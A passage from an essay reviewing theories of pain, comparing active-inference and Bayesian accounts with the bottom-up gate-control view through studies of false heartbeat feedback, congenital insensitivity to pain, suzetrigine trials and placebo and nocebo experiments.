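To explain why pain hurts, Kiverstein and colleagues draw on the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who thinks we feel a need when we are uncertain how to meet it. Shifting in a chair has predictable results, so the nociception that prompts it can stay unconscious. If so, the intensity of pain should depend on how uncertain the organism is about its safety. But a tattoo hurts even if the customer is sure it is safe, so the relevant uncertainty would have to lie in processes that her beliefs don't affect. Kiverstein and colleagues do not claim to have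 fully explained why these processes feel like anything.

### Learning by acting

Tabor and Burr apply active inference to how people learn from pain. An injured person has to decide when to rest and when to test what the body can do. Resting protects the injury but gives little information about whether it has healed.

Tabor and Burr criticize the standard theories, in which people learn associations, such as one between bending and back pain. They argue that these theories tend to treat pain as a stimulus, which confuses it with nociception. They also object that the theories give each association a single strength, without representing how uncertain the learner is, and make too little room for the learner's ability to seek out information. In a Bayesian model, the person instead predicts, with more or less precision, what an action will do to her body, and can act to find out whether she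 is right.

They illustrate this with a patient who predicts, with high precision, that using her knee will damage it. She also gives high precision to small fluctuations in the signals from the knee, which seem to confirm the threat. When an X-ray shows no structural cause, she suspects that the doctor has missed something. Her suspicion is a reasonable inference from her predictions, though it looks irrational to the doctor. Pain could persist because the prediction of threat is too precise, or because noisy signals from the body get too much weight.

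Avoidance could make this worse. Someone who stops bending her knee misses evidence of its recovery, much as happened with the broken wrist in the cast. Graded movement might therefore help, although an associative theory could also support it, since bending without harm should weaken the association.

Tabor and Burr acknowledge that their account describes behaviour but doesn't specify the neural mechanisms. They also report that Bayesian models had not yet outperformed temporal-difference models, in which the learner corrects each prediction using the next one.

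### The false heartbeat experiment

In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026) tested whether false information about the heart can change pain. They first calibrated electric shocks to each volunteer's finger and recorded the volunteer's heart rate before shocks. The volunteers then listened to heartbeats for a minute before each of 18 shocks, believing they were hearing their own hearts live. The sounds actually matched their earlier average rate in six trials, gradually sped up in six and gradually slowed down in six. After each shock, the volunteers rated its intensity from 0 to 100 and its unpleasantness from 1 to 5. The analysis included 34 people.

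A second experiment replaced the heartbeats with knocks on wood, and its analysis included 29 new participants. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the participants' differences.

| Measure | Heartbeats: faster vs slower | Heartbeats: faster vs accurate | Knocks: faster vs slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain intensity | 0.57 higher | 0.46 higher | 0.12, not significant |
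| Unpleasantness | 0.48 higher | 0.52 higher | 0.16, not significant |
| Actual heart rate | 0.36 lower | 0.38 lower | 0.19, not significant |

Faster false heartbeats made the same shocks seem more painful, while the volunteers' real hearts slowed down. The heart often slows while a person waits for a threat and speeds up once the pain arrives. Parrotta and colleagues therefore see both halves of active inference in the result. In their view, the false heartbeat led the brain to expect more pain, which both changed what the volunteers felt and prepared their bodies for a threat.

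Slower heartbeat sounds made no clear difference compared with accurate ones, which may be partly an artefact of the design. The procedure shortened or lengthened the interval between beats by 25%, so the fast sounds were a third faster than the accurate ones, but the slow sounds were only a fifth slower.

The comparison with the knocks is also weaker than it first appears. The difference in effect between the two experiments was barely significant for pain intensity (p = 0.044) and not significant for unpleasantness. Fast knocks increased pain intensity relative to knocks at the volunteer's own heart rate (*d* = 0.39), though this could be due to chance. The volunteers also knew what the heartbeats were supposed to mean, but nobody told them that the knocks meant anything. One reviewer of Parrotta and colleagues' article pointed out that they may therefore have ignored the knocks.

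Another reviewer suggested that an accelerating heartbeat is a sign of danger, as in a horror film, whether or not listeners take it for their own. Parrotta and colleagues reply that general arousal would have sped up the volunteers' hearts, which instead slowed. This is a good argument against the sounds being merely exciting, but it doesn't rule out a danger signal, because the researchers attribute the slowing itself to the expectation of a threat.

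Even if the volunteers did take the sounds for their own heartbeats, the experiment gives little support to the whole-body theory. Their pain ratings rose when they heard a false, faster heartbeat, while their actual heart rates slowed, so their pain followed what they believed about their hearts. We would expect this from a brain that uses cues about the body to estimate threat. The slowing shows that such a brain can also act on the heart, but the study was too small to examine how the slowing related to the pain ratings.

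### Causes of pain and parts of pain

The main objection to the whole-body theory is that hormones and immune cells may cause pain without being part of it, as a dentist's drill does. They could change how much something hurts by changing activity in the brain, while only the brain activity makes up the pain. Kiverstein and colleagues say that the whole system *constitutes* pain, but they end that part of their argument by concluding that it "could generate" painful experiences, which something that merely causes pain can also do.

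Colombetti and Zavala (2019) make a similar argument about stress in *Are emotional states based in the brain?* Levels of glucocorticoids, a group of stress hormones that includes cortisol, rise and fall roughly every hour. In animals, this rhythm continued when researchers blocked the pulsing signals from the brain. Rats also responded more strongly to a noise when their hormone levels were rising than when they were falling. So the brain does not fully control the stress response. Colombetti and Zavala conclude that stress takes place in the brain and body together, much as digestion takes place in several organs, not just the stomach.

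This argument is persuasive for stress, which they define as a condition that need not be conscious. But they expressly set feelings aside, and pain is a feeling. The liver is part of digestion because it helps to break down food, but it is unclear what an adrenal gland would have to do to be part of a feeling.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2020), in *Attuning to the World*, answer the objection for consciousness in general. They argue that a process can't exist at a single moment. Even water has its familiar properties only because groups of molecules keep forming and breaking up. If an experience is a process, then earlier events can be part of it. Philosophers usually say that causes unfold over time, whereas constitution holds at a single moment, as when bronze makes up a statue. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein replace this distinction with one between "mere causes" and "constituent causes".

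This removes one reason for excluding the body, that hormones act on the brain through a chain of causes that takes time, but it doesn't provide a reason for including it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein suggest identifying constituents by their "most salient" causal roles, but what is salient depends on what we are trying to explain. Cortisol may matter a great deal in explaining why someone's back has hurt for years and hardly at all in explaining why a pinprick hurts now. The philosopher Beate Krickel has also argued that their account fails to settle the dispute, an objection that *Commentary on "Extended Cognition and the Search for the Mark of Constitution"* takes up.

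A direct test would remove the contribution of hormones and immune cells while keeping the brain's activity exactly the same, and check whether the pain changed. This is practically impossible in a living person, because changing the body also changes the brain. The dispute may therefore make little difference to how doctors treat pain, but it matters for whether a brain emulated without a body could be in pain.

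## The case that pain depends on signals from the body

On the bottom-up view, hormones and immune cells may contribute to pain, but pain occurs only if nerve signals reach the brain. In the view's best-known model, the gate control theory that Melzack and Wall published in 1965, the brain also influences how much an injury hurts, so the amount of pain need not match the severity of the injury.

### The gate in the spinal cord

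In the older model that Melzack and Wall attacked, a direct line ran from the injured tissue to the brain. This model could not easily explain what doctors had seen during and after the Second World War. *Objectifying "Pain" in the Modern Neurosciences* lists some of the puzzles: similar injuries caused very different amounts of suffering, and placebos relieved pain.

The gate works through small inhibitory cells in the outer layers of the dorsal horn, which can block a nociceptive signal before it reaches the neurons that project to the brain. Touch fibres excite these cells, which is why rubbing a bumped elbow helps. Some clinics apply the same principle by stimulating the skin electrically to relieve pain. The brain also sends signals to the gate, and these can reflect emotion and past experience.

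The wiring proposed in the gate control theory has not held up well. *Pain modulation in the spinal cord* calls the original theory over-simple and notes that it rested on very little data, as Wall acknowledged in 1996. The general idea of a gate has held up better. *The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited* quotes Wall's verdict: "That a gate control exists is no longer open to doubt".

What matters most for the bottom-up view is that a gate scales a signal, not how the gate is wired. Scaling leaves room for placebo and nocebo effects, but it can't produce pain when there is no signal. Melzack later gave up this restriction because patients with severed spinal cords still felt pain below the break. To explain that pain, a defender of the bottom-up view has to say that nerve cells above the break are still firing.

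### Stronger stimuli hurt more

Above the pain threshold, people rate a hotter probe or a stronger shock as more painful. Laboratories depend on this relationship, as Parrotta and colleagues did when they calibrated the shocks for each volunteer before playing any heartbeats. Expectation shifts the ratings, but people who expect relief still rate a strong shock above a weak one. If pain were mainly the brain's guess, a firm enough guess should make the strength of the stimulus irrelevant.

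The inferential view also predicts that ratings will rise with the stimulus. The signal affects the weighted average unless its precision is zero. When the expectation and the signal are equally precise, each extra point of signal adds half a point of pain. The rise in ratings therefore refutes only a theory in which expectation alone determines pain, and none of the accounts described so far is that extreme.

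The two views do differ on the shape of the rise. Take the volunteer who expects a pain of 30 from a hot probe after rubbing on a cream. In the simplest version of the gate, her expectation multiplies every signal by the same number. If that number is 0.75, a signal of 60 feels like 45, exactly as it does under Bayes's rule with equal precisions. At other strengths the predictions come apart:

| Signal | Felt pain if expectation scales the signal (× 0.75) | Felt pain if the brain averages (expects 30, equal precision) |
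|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 | 45 |
| 40 | 30 | 35 |
| 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | 15 |

In the third row, if the brain averages, a cream that leads the volunteer to expect a pain of 30 should, surprisingly, make a signal of 20 feel worse, because the expectation raises the average. If the cream instead partly closes a gate, the signal should feel milder. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the heat unpredictably after the same cue, so that the volunteer could not adjust the gate to suit each stimulus. Even then the result could be hard to interpret, because ratings need not rise in a straight line with the signal, and a gate that also added a fixed amount to every signal could produce ratings that look like averaging.

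Supporters of the inferential view can also object to the choice of evidence. A brief, well-controlled burst of heat is a precise signal, so expectation should have little weight in the experiments that show the clearest rise. Doctors criticized laboratory studies of pain long before there were Bayesian accounts of it. According to *Pain Sensitivity*, a history of the subject, the French surgeon René Leriche argued in 1938 that a passing prick in a healthy person has little in common with pain that lasts for months or years.

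Injury and pain are less closely linked outside the laboratory, as the scans of arthritic knees showed. But the scans show damage, not how often the nociceptors in the joint fire. On the bottom-up view, pain depends on that firing rate, which may be low even in a badly worn knee.

### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, although their sense of touch is normal. In one well-studied form of this condition, neither copy of the gene *SCN9A* works. This gene encodes Nav1.7, one of the channels that let sodium into nerve cells so the cells can fire. Nav1.7 amplifies small voltage changes in a nociceptor until they are large enough to set off an impulse.

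*Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* describes babies who bite their tongues and lips without distress. Patients feel light touch, vibration and joint position normally, and most of their other senses work, but many cannot smell. Ancuceanu, Ribigan and colleagues (2026) report in *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years* that people with this condition go through fractures, burns, dental work and childbirth without pain.

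Parents and doctors constantly tell people born unable to feel pain what is dangerous, and these people can see a broken leg as well as anyone. If pain is the brain's estimate of threat to the body, seeing their own broken leg should raise that estimate, yet the leg does not hurt. On the bottom-up view, it does not hurt because the signal from the body is missing.

Proponents of the inferential account can reply that such a person has had no chance to learn a prior for pain. She can believe that burns hurt because people have told her so, much as a person blind from birth can believe that tomatoes are red, but being told doesn't give her brain a model of what a burn feels like. Every bump and scald has arrived without a nociceptive signal, so by adulthood her brain may predict the absence of pain with high precision.

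This reply is reasonable, but it requires supporters of the inferential view to say which parts of the brain's model are inborn and which need nociceptive input to develop. Melzack thought that genes build much of the neuromatrix, which would fit the phantom limbs felt by people born without a limb. If the brain comes with a ready-made model of bodily pain, a lack of experience can't fully explain why a broken leg doesn't hurt. The first case in the medical literature, from 1932, raises the same problem. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* mentions that this person apparently felt no pain except headache. The person therefore had some chance to learn what pain is like, yet injuries still did not hurt. Perhaps the brain has to learn pain separately for each part of the body, though one old case is weak evidence.

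A lack of working nociceptors may also not fully explain why some people are born unable to feel pain. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* cites studies of patients that found no working C-fibre nociceptors. In mice without Nav1.7, however, the nociceptors still respond but release much less transmitter in the spinal cord, partly because of the body's own opioids. Ancuceanu and colleagues report that the opioid blocker naloxone largely reverses the painlessness in both mice and humans, but they also cite a conflicting finding that when the gene was deleted in adult mice, the loss of pain did not depend on opioids. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* reports that Nav1.7 is also present in parts of the brain, so losing it may affect more than the peripheral nerves.

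None of this weakens the bottom-up view much, since a signal that stops at the first synapse in the spinal cord still doesn't reach the brain. The naloxone finding may even support it. If a drug that lets the signal through can cause pain in someone who has never felt any, then she had lacked the signal and did not need a learned prior to feel pain. The inferential formula is consistent with this too, because a person with no particular expectation feels whatever the signal indicates. But if a lifetime of painless injuries has led her brain to expect no pain, the formula predicts that her first pains should be milder than later ones from the same stimulus. This would be hard to test with so few patients in the world.

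The brain may need nociceptive input every time something hurts, or only during development, while it learns to produce pain. Studies of people born without this input cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because such people have lacked it at both stages. A few of them have reported pain after nerve injury, which complicates the matter further.

### Drugs that cannot reach the brain

Local anaesthetics relieve pain by blocking nerve signals, but they also block touch and movement. Suzetrigine is more selective. It blocks Nav1.8, a sodium channel that carries most of the current in many nociceptors once an impulse has begun and helps them keep firing. Nav1.8 is absent from the brain and spinal cord, and little of the drug enters them. The FDA approved suzetrigine on 30 January 2025 (IASP, *FDA Approves Non-Opioid Treatment for Moderate to Severe Acute Pain*).

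Bertoch, D'Aunno and colleagues (2025), in *Suzetrigine, a Non-Opioid NaV1.8 Inhibitor*, tested suzetrigine in two trials, one with 1,118 patients after a tummy tuck (abdominoplasty) and one with 1,073 after bunion surgery. They randomly assigned patients to suzetrigine, a placebo, or the opioid hydrocodone combined with paracetamol. Neither patients nor staff knew who received which treatment. Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10, and the main measure was the sum of each patient's reductions in pain over 48 hours.

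| | Tummy tuck | Bunion surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over placebo, summed over 48 hours (95% confidence interval) | 48.4 (33.6 to 63.1) | 29.3 (14.0 to 44.6) |
| The same, as an average at any one time | about 1.0 point | about 0.6 points |
| Median time to a 2-point reduction, suzetrigine | 119 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Median time to a 2-point reduction, placebo | 480 minutes | 480 minutes |

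The averages in the second row are the totals divided by 48, and they make the effect look smaller than the headline figures do. Suzetrigine did not beat the opioid combination in either trial, though Ancuceanu and colleagues note that the opioid dose was low. Patients also had other treatments. *Suzetrigine as a Non-Opioid Analgesic* (2025), from ASRA, a society of anaesthetists who specialise in regional anaesthesia and pain, notes that patients in the bunion trial had nerve blocks until the day after surgery, and that nobody knows how much this affected the results.

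Still, the trials' design makes them good evidence that the signal matters. Because patients did not know which treatment they had, expectations should have been about the same in each group. The drug changed the firing of peripheral nerves, and pain decreased. The inferential view can explain this, since lowering the signal lowers the average. Patients on the placebo also improved, which may also fit that view, but without an untreated group, the trials can't show how much of that improvement was a placebo effect.

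The sciatica trial seems harder for the bottom-up view to explain. The drug's maker, Vertex (2024), gave suzetrigine or a placebo for 12 weeks to patients with leg pain from a damaged or compressed nerve root in the lower back. Average pain fell by 2.02 points on the drug, from 6.33, and by 1.98 on the placebo, from 6.05. Vertex said it had not designed the trial to compare the two groups. After the trial, it looked at the roughly 40% of clinics where the placebo group had improved least, and found a wider gap between drug and placebo there. This is weak evidence because results vary between clinics by chance, so picking the clinics where the placebo did worst will tend to make the drug look better even if it does nothing.

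The inferential view can explain why the drug would help less with sciatica than after surgery. Suppose the drug cuts a signal from 60 to 40. For a surgical patient with no particular expectation, pain also falls from 60 to 40. If years of sciatica have left a patient with a firm expectation of 60, and that expectation carries 80% of the weight, pain falls only to 56. On this view, a drug that works only on the nerves should do least for people with long-standing, ambiguous pain, and a convincing placebo should do most for the same people.

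Defenders of the bottom-up view can explain the same result without appealing to expectations. Sciatica often gets better by itself, so both groups might have improved anyway. A damaged nerve root may also fire through channels that suzetrigine does not block. Drugs aimed at another channel, Nav1.7, failed repeatedly in trials, and Ancuceanu and colleagues suggest that other channels may have compensated and that doses may have blocked too little of the target. Researchers could test the two explanations by recording from patients' nociceptors during treatment. If the firing fell sharply but the pain did not, that would be evidence against the bottom-up view.

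Other results have not settled the question. Fierce Biotech's *Vertex passes neuropathic pain test, teeing up pivotal trials* reported that in an earlier 12-week trial of 192 patients with diabetic nerve pain, pain fell by 2.11 to 2.26 points at three doses of suzetrigine. But the trial compared suzetrigine with another drug, pregabalin, and given the sciatica trial's results, a fall of about 2 points means little without a placebo group. Vertex (2026) expected to finish enrolling patients for two larger trials in diabetic nerve pain by the end of 2026. At least one includes a placebo group, and FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06628908* lists its completion date as May 2027. For acute pain, Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) described a study of 47 surgical patients, but they all knew they were taking the drug, so the study cannot separate the drug's effect from that of their expectations. GMJ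 News' *Latigo's non-opioid pain drug shows promise in mid-stage trial* (2026) reported a positive result for a competing drug, LTG-001.

### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that nociceptive signals are the usual cause of pain, that stronger signals usually hurt more, that blocking them usually helps, and that expectation changes the pain people report. This agreement is enough for most of medicine, so a surgeon deciding how to treat a patient's pain after an operation doesn't need to choose between the two views.

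The two views disagree about the last row of the table, where the signal is zero. On a strict bottom-up view, no expectation can produce pain there, while on the inferential view an expectation can, but need not. If the brain treats the missing signal as unreliable, the expectation dominates. If it treats the missing signal as precise evidence that the body is safe, with an SD of 5 instead of 10, the volunteer who expected 30 feels only 6. With an even smaller SD, she would feel almost no pain.

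Pain would therefore be the more informative result of such a test. If someone who had felt pain before and firmly expected it now felt it without any signal, that would refute the strict bottom-up view. The absence of pain would be compatible with the inferential view, as long as its supporters had shown independently, before seeing the result, that the brain treated the absence of a signal as precise evidence. Otherwise the theory could fit any result. Defenders of the bottom-up view, for their part, can always explain pain by suggesting that a nociceptor, or a cell in the spinal cord or thalamus, was firing undetected. Neither a harmless stimulus to the skin nor an amputation rules that out.

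## Whether expectations shift pain as Bayes's rule predicts

The inferential view also makes predictions about ordinary pain, where there is a signal, and these are much easier to test. If pain is a precision-weighted average of expectation and signal, people's ratings should move towards the pain they expect, and move further when they are sure what to expect. If the brain computes this average by predictive coding, it should carry separate signals for the expectation and the prediction error.

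The prediction about certainty is the hardest to meet. Suppose a stimulus produces a signal of 50 (SD 10), and a cue leads a volunteer to expect a pain of either 30 or 70. She may be confident (SD 5) or unsure (SD 12.5). The table shows how much pain she should feel under Bayes's rule and under two simpler ideas. In the first, her pain is the average of the signal and her expectation, however sure she is. The second adds 5 points to that average when she is unsure, on the assumption that uncertainty is unpleasant.

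| Expected pain | Bayes's rule | Expectation counts for half | Expectation counts for half, uncertainty adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, confident | 34 | 40 | 40 |
| 30, unsure | 42 | 40 | 45 |
| 70, confident | 66 | 60 | 60 |
| 70, unsure | 58 | 60 | 65 |

When a volunteer expects mild pain, Bayes's rule predicts that being unsure will make the stimulus hurt more, but this would also happen if uncertainty were unpleasant. Only the cue for severe pain separates these explanations, because an unsure volunteer should then feel less pain than a confident one under Bayes's rule, and more if uncertainty is unpleasant. Placebo experiments lead people to expect relief, so they cannot make this comparison.

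### Ratings move towards the cue

Expectations almost certainly shift pain ratings. In *The subjective experience of pain*, Koyama, McHaffie and colleagues (2005) scanned volunteers' brains while giving them heat preceded by cues to its intensity. When the volunteers expected less pain, they reported much less, and regions that respond to pain, such as the primary somatosensory cortex and the insula, were less active.

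Later experiments indicate the size of the effect. In *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, volunteers rated the same medium heat 4.3 after a cue for strong pain and 2.9 after a cue for weak pain. On average, they rated the hottest stimulus 7.1 and the mildest 2.0. The effect was smaller in *Investigation of the neural basis of expectation-based analgesia in the human brainstem*, where ratings fell from 48.8 to 42.6 when people expected the heat to be 1°C lower than it was.

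The bottom-up view allows for such shifts too, so the question is whether certainty changes them in the way that Bayes's rule requires.

### Does uncertainty weaken expectations or add pain?

In 2008, Brown and others gave 15 volunteers laser pulses of low, medium or high intensity. Some cues correctly indicated the coming intensity, and others gave no information about it. Ratings moved towards the indicated intensity, as they should if a definite expectation carries more weight than a vague one.

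Yoshida and others (2013) tried to separate how much pain people expect from how sure they are. Before each stimulus, volunteers saw how a group had rated it. Their ratings moved towards the group's average, but the stimulus also hurt more when the group disagreed. Under Bayes's rule, disagreement should only reduce the average's influence, which would raise pain when the average was low and lower it when the average was high.

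*Expectation generation and its effect on subsequent pain and visual perception* (Botvinik-Nezer, Geuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that a direct replication of this finding failed and that a meta-analysis of 70 studies found no overall effect of predictability on pain. In those studies, people felt more pain in whichever condition, predictable or unpredictable, made them more anxious and led them to expect more pain. Some experimenters who meant to change only certainty may therefore also have changed how much pain people expected. The meta-analysis also covered uncertainty about when, where and for how long the pain would occur, so it may have missed an effect specific to uncertainty about intensity.

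In *The periaqueductal gray and Bayesian integration in placebo analgesia*, Grahl, Onat and Büchel (2018) varied how reliable a treatment seemed. They told 62 healthy men that a device relieved pain by stimulating the skin electrically, although it was switched off. During training, they secretly lowered the heat whenever the device was supposedly on, which reduced the pain from a calibrated rating of 70 to an average of 30. The reduction was the same every time for one group and varied around the same average for the other. In the test, the heat was equally strong with and without the supposed treatment.

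Men who had experienced steady relief rated their pain 7.0 points lower with the device, compared with 1.2 points for men who had experienced variable relief. Results varied widely within each group (SDs of 11 and 25), so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Grahl and colleagues also left 13 men out of this comparison to ensure that the groups differed in how variable the relief had felt. Excluding them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because men who rate pain erratically may differ from others in other ways.

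The result fits Bayes's rule, but it could also arise if variable relief made the men uneasy and the unease added to their pain. An analysis of all 62 men better distinguishes these explanations. The placebo effect was smaller in men whose treated pain had varied more. Bayes's rule predicts this because a vague expectation should count for less, but unpleasant uncertainty could also explain it. The effect also tended to be larger in men whose untreated pain had varied more. Bayes's rule predicts this too, because an expectation should count for more when the pain signal is vague, and unpleasant uncertainty doesn't explain it. However, this second pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

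Grahl and colleagues also compared a Bayesian model with one in which the training had no influence. The Bayesian model did clearly better for 31 men and worse for 7, with no clear difference for the other 24. But the no-influence model was easy to beat, and a more informative comparison would have been with a model in which training reduced everyone's pain by a fixed share, regardless of precision.

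### When people choose their own pain

Habermann and Büchel (2025), in *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, used both mild and strong heat, which can help to distinguish an effect of Bayes's rule from an effect of unpleasant uncertainty. In some runs, volunteers chose whether the next stimulus would be low, medium or high. In others, the computer chose the level and either told them or didn't. The first study had 54 participants. The second had 59, took place in a brain scanner, and matched the order of the stimuli more closely between conditions.

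| Average pain rating | Chosen | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low heat, first study | 9.8 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Low heat, second study | 9.4 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| High heat, first study | 74.6 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| High heat, second study | 68.7 | 67.2 | 65.6 |

Someone who doesn't know how much heat is coming should expect something in the middle. Under Bayes's rule, this expectation should make low heat hurt more and high heat hurt less. Low heat did hurt more in both studies, but high heat hurt only slightly less in the second study (1.6 points) and no less in the first. Uncertainty may have added some pain, offsetting most of the reduction at high heat. Or the volunteers may have expected more than the middle level, in which case Bayes's rule would predict a larger change for low heat than for high heat.

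Habermann and Büchel were mainly interested in control. Choosing a stimulus gives no more information about its strength than an announcement does, yet in the second study people who chose gave slightly more extreme and more consistent ratings. The typical SD of a person's ratings was 9.7 with choice and 10.8 with an announcement. In the first study, these differences were too small to be clear.

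Habermann and Büchel conclude that control makes expectations more precise. Their model in which control changes precision fitted better than one in which it changes how much pain people expect. But the second model kept precision the same in both conditions, so it could not reproduce the difference in consistency. A fairer comparison would include a model in which control can change both the expected pain and its precision.

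Bayes's rule alone also doesn't explain why the average ratings moved. If someone expects 30 and the signal is 30, the rule gives 30 however precise the expectation is, so greater precision should make the ratings more consistent but not more extreme. To explain the shift, Habermann and Büchel need the additional, plausible assumption that the possible range of pain has hard limits, at the pain threshold and at the most a person can tolerate. The greater consistency could also have a simpler cause, since people who have just chosen "low" may remember the choice better when they give their rating.

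### Spread-out cues

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested precision more directly. They showed 45 volunteers ten marks on a scale and said that these were other people's ratings of the coming stimulus. The marks were actually unrelated to the stimulus. They averaged 30 or 70 and were either close together or spread out. The volunteers then received painful heat or saw a flickering checkerboard, and rated the pain or the checkerboard's contrast.

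Ratings of both the checkerboards and the pain moved towards the average of the marks. Spreading the marks out weakened this pull for the checkerboards, as Bayes's rule predicts (p = 0.008). It also weakened the pull for pain, but not significantly (p = 0.095). The estimated effects were −0.056 for vision and −0.036 for pain, each with a standard error of about 0.02, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues conclude that precise cues have a stronger influence in vision only, but their experiment leaves open whether precision matters for pain.

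Spread-out marks also raised pain ratings overall, as in Yoshida's experiment, but the effect was very small and disappeared when the researchers didn't correct for changes over the course of the session. If the effect is real, it is hard to explain by higher expected pain, because the same volunteers had said they expected slightly less pain from spread-out marks in an earlier task, where they saw the marks but received no heat.

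Two other results fit a Bayesian account poorly. The marks still influenced ratings at the end of the experiment, although a good Bayesian learner would have noticed that they were useless. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues mention the possibility that expectations change what people feel, and that the changed feeling then seems to confirm the expectation. The marks' influence also showed no sign of levelling off when they were far from the pain a person would normally have felt. A brain that works out whether a cue and a signal belong together should start to ignore the cue when the two differ enough. An earlier study by Hird and others did find such a limit, and Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had not designed their experiment to look for one.

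Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic expectation strength and precision shape human pain perception*, found the opposite of what Bayes's rule predicts. They gave 72 volunteers 160 laser pulses each. One cue was followed by a strong pulse 75% of the time, and another by a weak pulse equally often. The researchers estimated how much pain a volunteer expected from a running average of earlier pain, weighted towards recent trials. This average matched the volunteers' reported expectations better than the cue alone did. The researchers estimated the precision of each expectation from how much the running average had recently varied.

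Ratings rose strongly with expected pain, especially when precision was low. Li and colleagues suggest that uncertainty makes people rely more on their predictions, whereas Bayes's rule implies that people should rely less on a prediction they are unsure of. The result is not decisive, because the volunteers never said how sure they were, and the calculated precision may not reflect their certainty. Precision was also lower after the cue for strong pain, so its effect is harder to separate from that of expected pain.

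### Expecting to wait

People also form expectations about when pain will come. Many would rather have an unavoidable painful shock now than later, which researchers attribute to dread. Strube and Büchel (2026), in *Temporal predictions shape somatosensory perception*, asked whether expecting to wait makes the pain itself feel worse. They used cues to make 35 volunteers expect a stimulus after 0, 2 or 4 seconds, and sometimes delivered it at a different time.

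Volunteers rated painful heat at 72.2 on average when they expected it after 4 seconds and at 70.9 when they expected it immediately. How long they actually waited made no difference, at least over these few seconds. Harmless cold also seemed more intense when they expected to wait, so dread of pain is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In an exploratory analysis, Strube and Büchel compared a Bayesian model in which expecting a delay raises the expected intensity with one in which it changes the precision. The first model fitted better. They assumed that people had expected a weaker stimulus than they received. Bayes's rule is compatible with a shift in expected intensity, but it doesn't explain why expecting a four-second wait should cause one.

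### Separate signals for prediction and error

Pain ratings can't show whether the brain uses predictive coding. In *Functional dissociation of stimulus intensity encoding and predictive coding of pain*, Geuter, Boll and colleagues (2017) looked for separate prediction and error signals, using an experiment much like the one Büchel and colleagues had proposed. Before each heat stimulus, the 28 volunteers saw one of three cues, which indicated a 25%, 50% or 75% chance that the heat would be painful rather than warm.

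A higher probability of pain increased the anterior insula's response to warm stimuli and decreased its response to painful ones. A scanner should record this pattern if its signal is the sum of a prediction of pain and an error that occurs when the stimulus is more painful than predicted. The error contributed about twice as much to the signal as the prediction. The volunteers' sweating and pupil size followed the same pattern, and the data for these two measures were at least 400 times more probable under the predictive-coding model than under a model based on heat alone or on heat plus expectation.

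However, surprise alone could produce the same pattern. Painful heat is most surprising after the 25% cue, and warmth is most surprising after the 75% cue. Many kinds of surprising events widen the pupils, and the anterior insula also responds to unexpectedly intense sounds. The study also did not show that the cues changed how much the heat hurt. Volunteers said only whether each stimulus was painful, and their answers matched the stimulus 94% of the time.

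Activity in the posterior insula tracked the heat regardless of the cue. So did the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of brain activity that researchers use to estimate pain from scans. The insula result counts against the idea that the posterior insula carries the error signal for pain, although Chen's review cites a study that found such a signal there.

The periaqueductal gray, which helps to control the descending pathway, is another candidate. *Representation of aversive prediction errors in the human periaqueductal gray* (Roy, Shohamy and colleagues, 2014) linked it to errors in predicting unpleasant events. Other studies have linked it to precision. Grahl and colleagues found more activity there in men whose expectations were less precise relative to the signal. In Habermann and Büchel's second study, it was least active when people chose the heat and most active when they did not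 know what was coming. *Predictability-mediated pain modulation in context of multiple cues* similarly reports that activity and ratings were lower when people were certain about the pain, but only in the second session.

These results all show that uncertainty makes the periaqueductal gray more active, but they don't show that this region encodes precision. The region also coordinates defensive behaviour, and an uncertain threat may call for more preparation than a known one. People who know what is coming also have smaller prediction errors, so their lower activity could reflect either the precision of their expectations or the size of their errors.

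Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did not find an effect of precision in the periaqueductal gray. The region was slightly more active after cues for mild pain, as an error signal should be, but this result was not significant after correction for the number of regions tested. Precision had an effect during pain only in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward and motivation. There, the average of the marks affected activity less when the marks were close together, the reverse of what one would expect from a region that combines expectation and signal by Bayes's rule. No region's activity matched the way precision had affected the ratings.

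Li and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and found that brain responses to the laser pulse were weaker when expectations were precise. Before the pulse, precise expectations were also associated with stronger alpha waves, a slow rhythm, over the brain area that receives signals from the stimulated hand. Li and colleagues interpret these waves as a sign that the brain is damping the incoming signal. If they are right, the recordings fit Bayes's rule better than the ratings from the same experiment do, because a precise expectation should reduce the relative weight of the signal.

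### Why harm outweighs relief

Under Bayes's rule, expecting more pain should raise pain by as much as expecting less pain lowers it, if the two expectations are equally precise and equally far from the signal. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Nocebo effects are stronger and more persistent than placebo effects*, found that expecting more pain had a much larger effect.

In one experiment, researchers told 104 volunteers that electrical stimulation of the arm could reduce or increase pain, depending on its frequency. The stimulation was a sham. During training, the researchers secretly changed the heat from a level calibrated to feel like 60, lowering it to 40 when the stimulation was supposed to relieve pain and raising it to 80 when it was supposed to worsen it. In the tests, the heat was always at the level calibrated to 60.

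| | Nocebo effect | Placebo effect |
|---|---|---|
| During training, with different heat | 33.1 | 23.2 |
| Test on day 1, with the same heat | 11.3 | 4.2 |
| Test on day 8, with the same heat | 8.9 | 4.6 |

The nocebo effect was still larger than the placebo effect after a week, but it shrank between the two tests, while the placebo effect did not. The title's claim that the nocebo effect is more persistent therefore needs qualifying.

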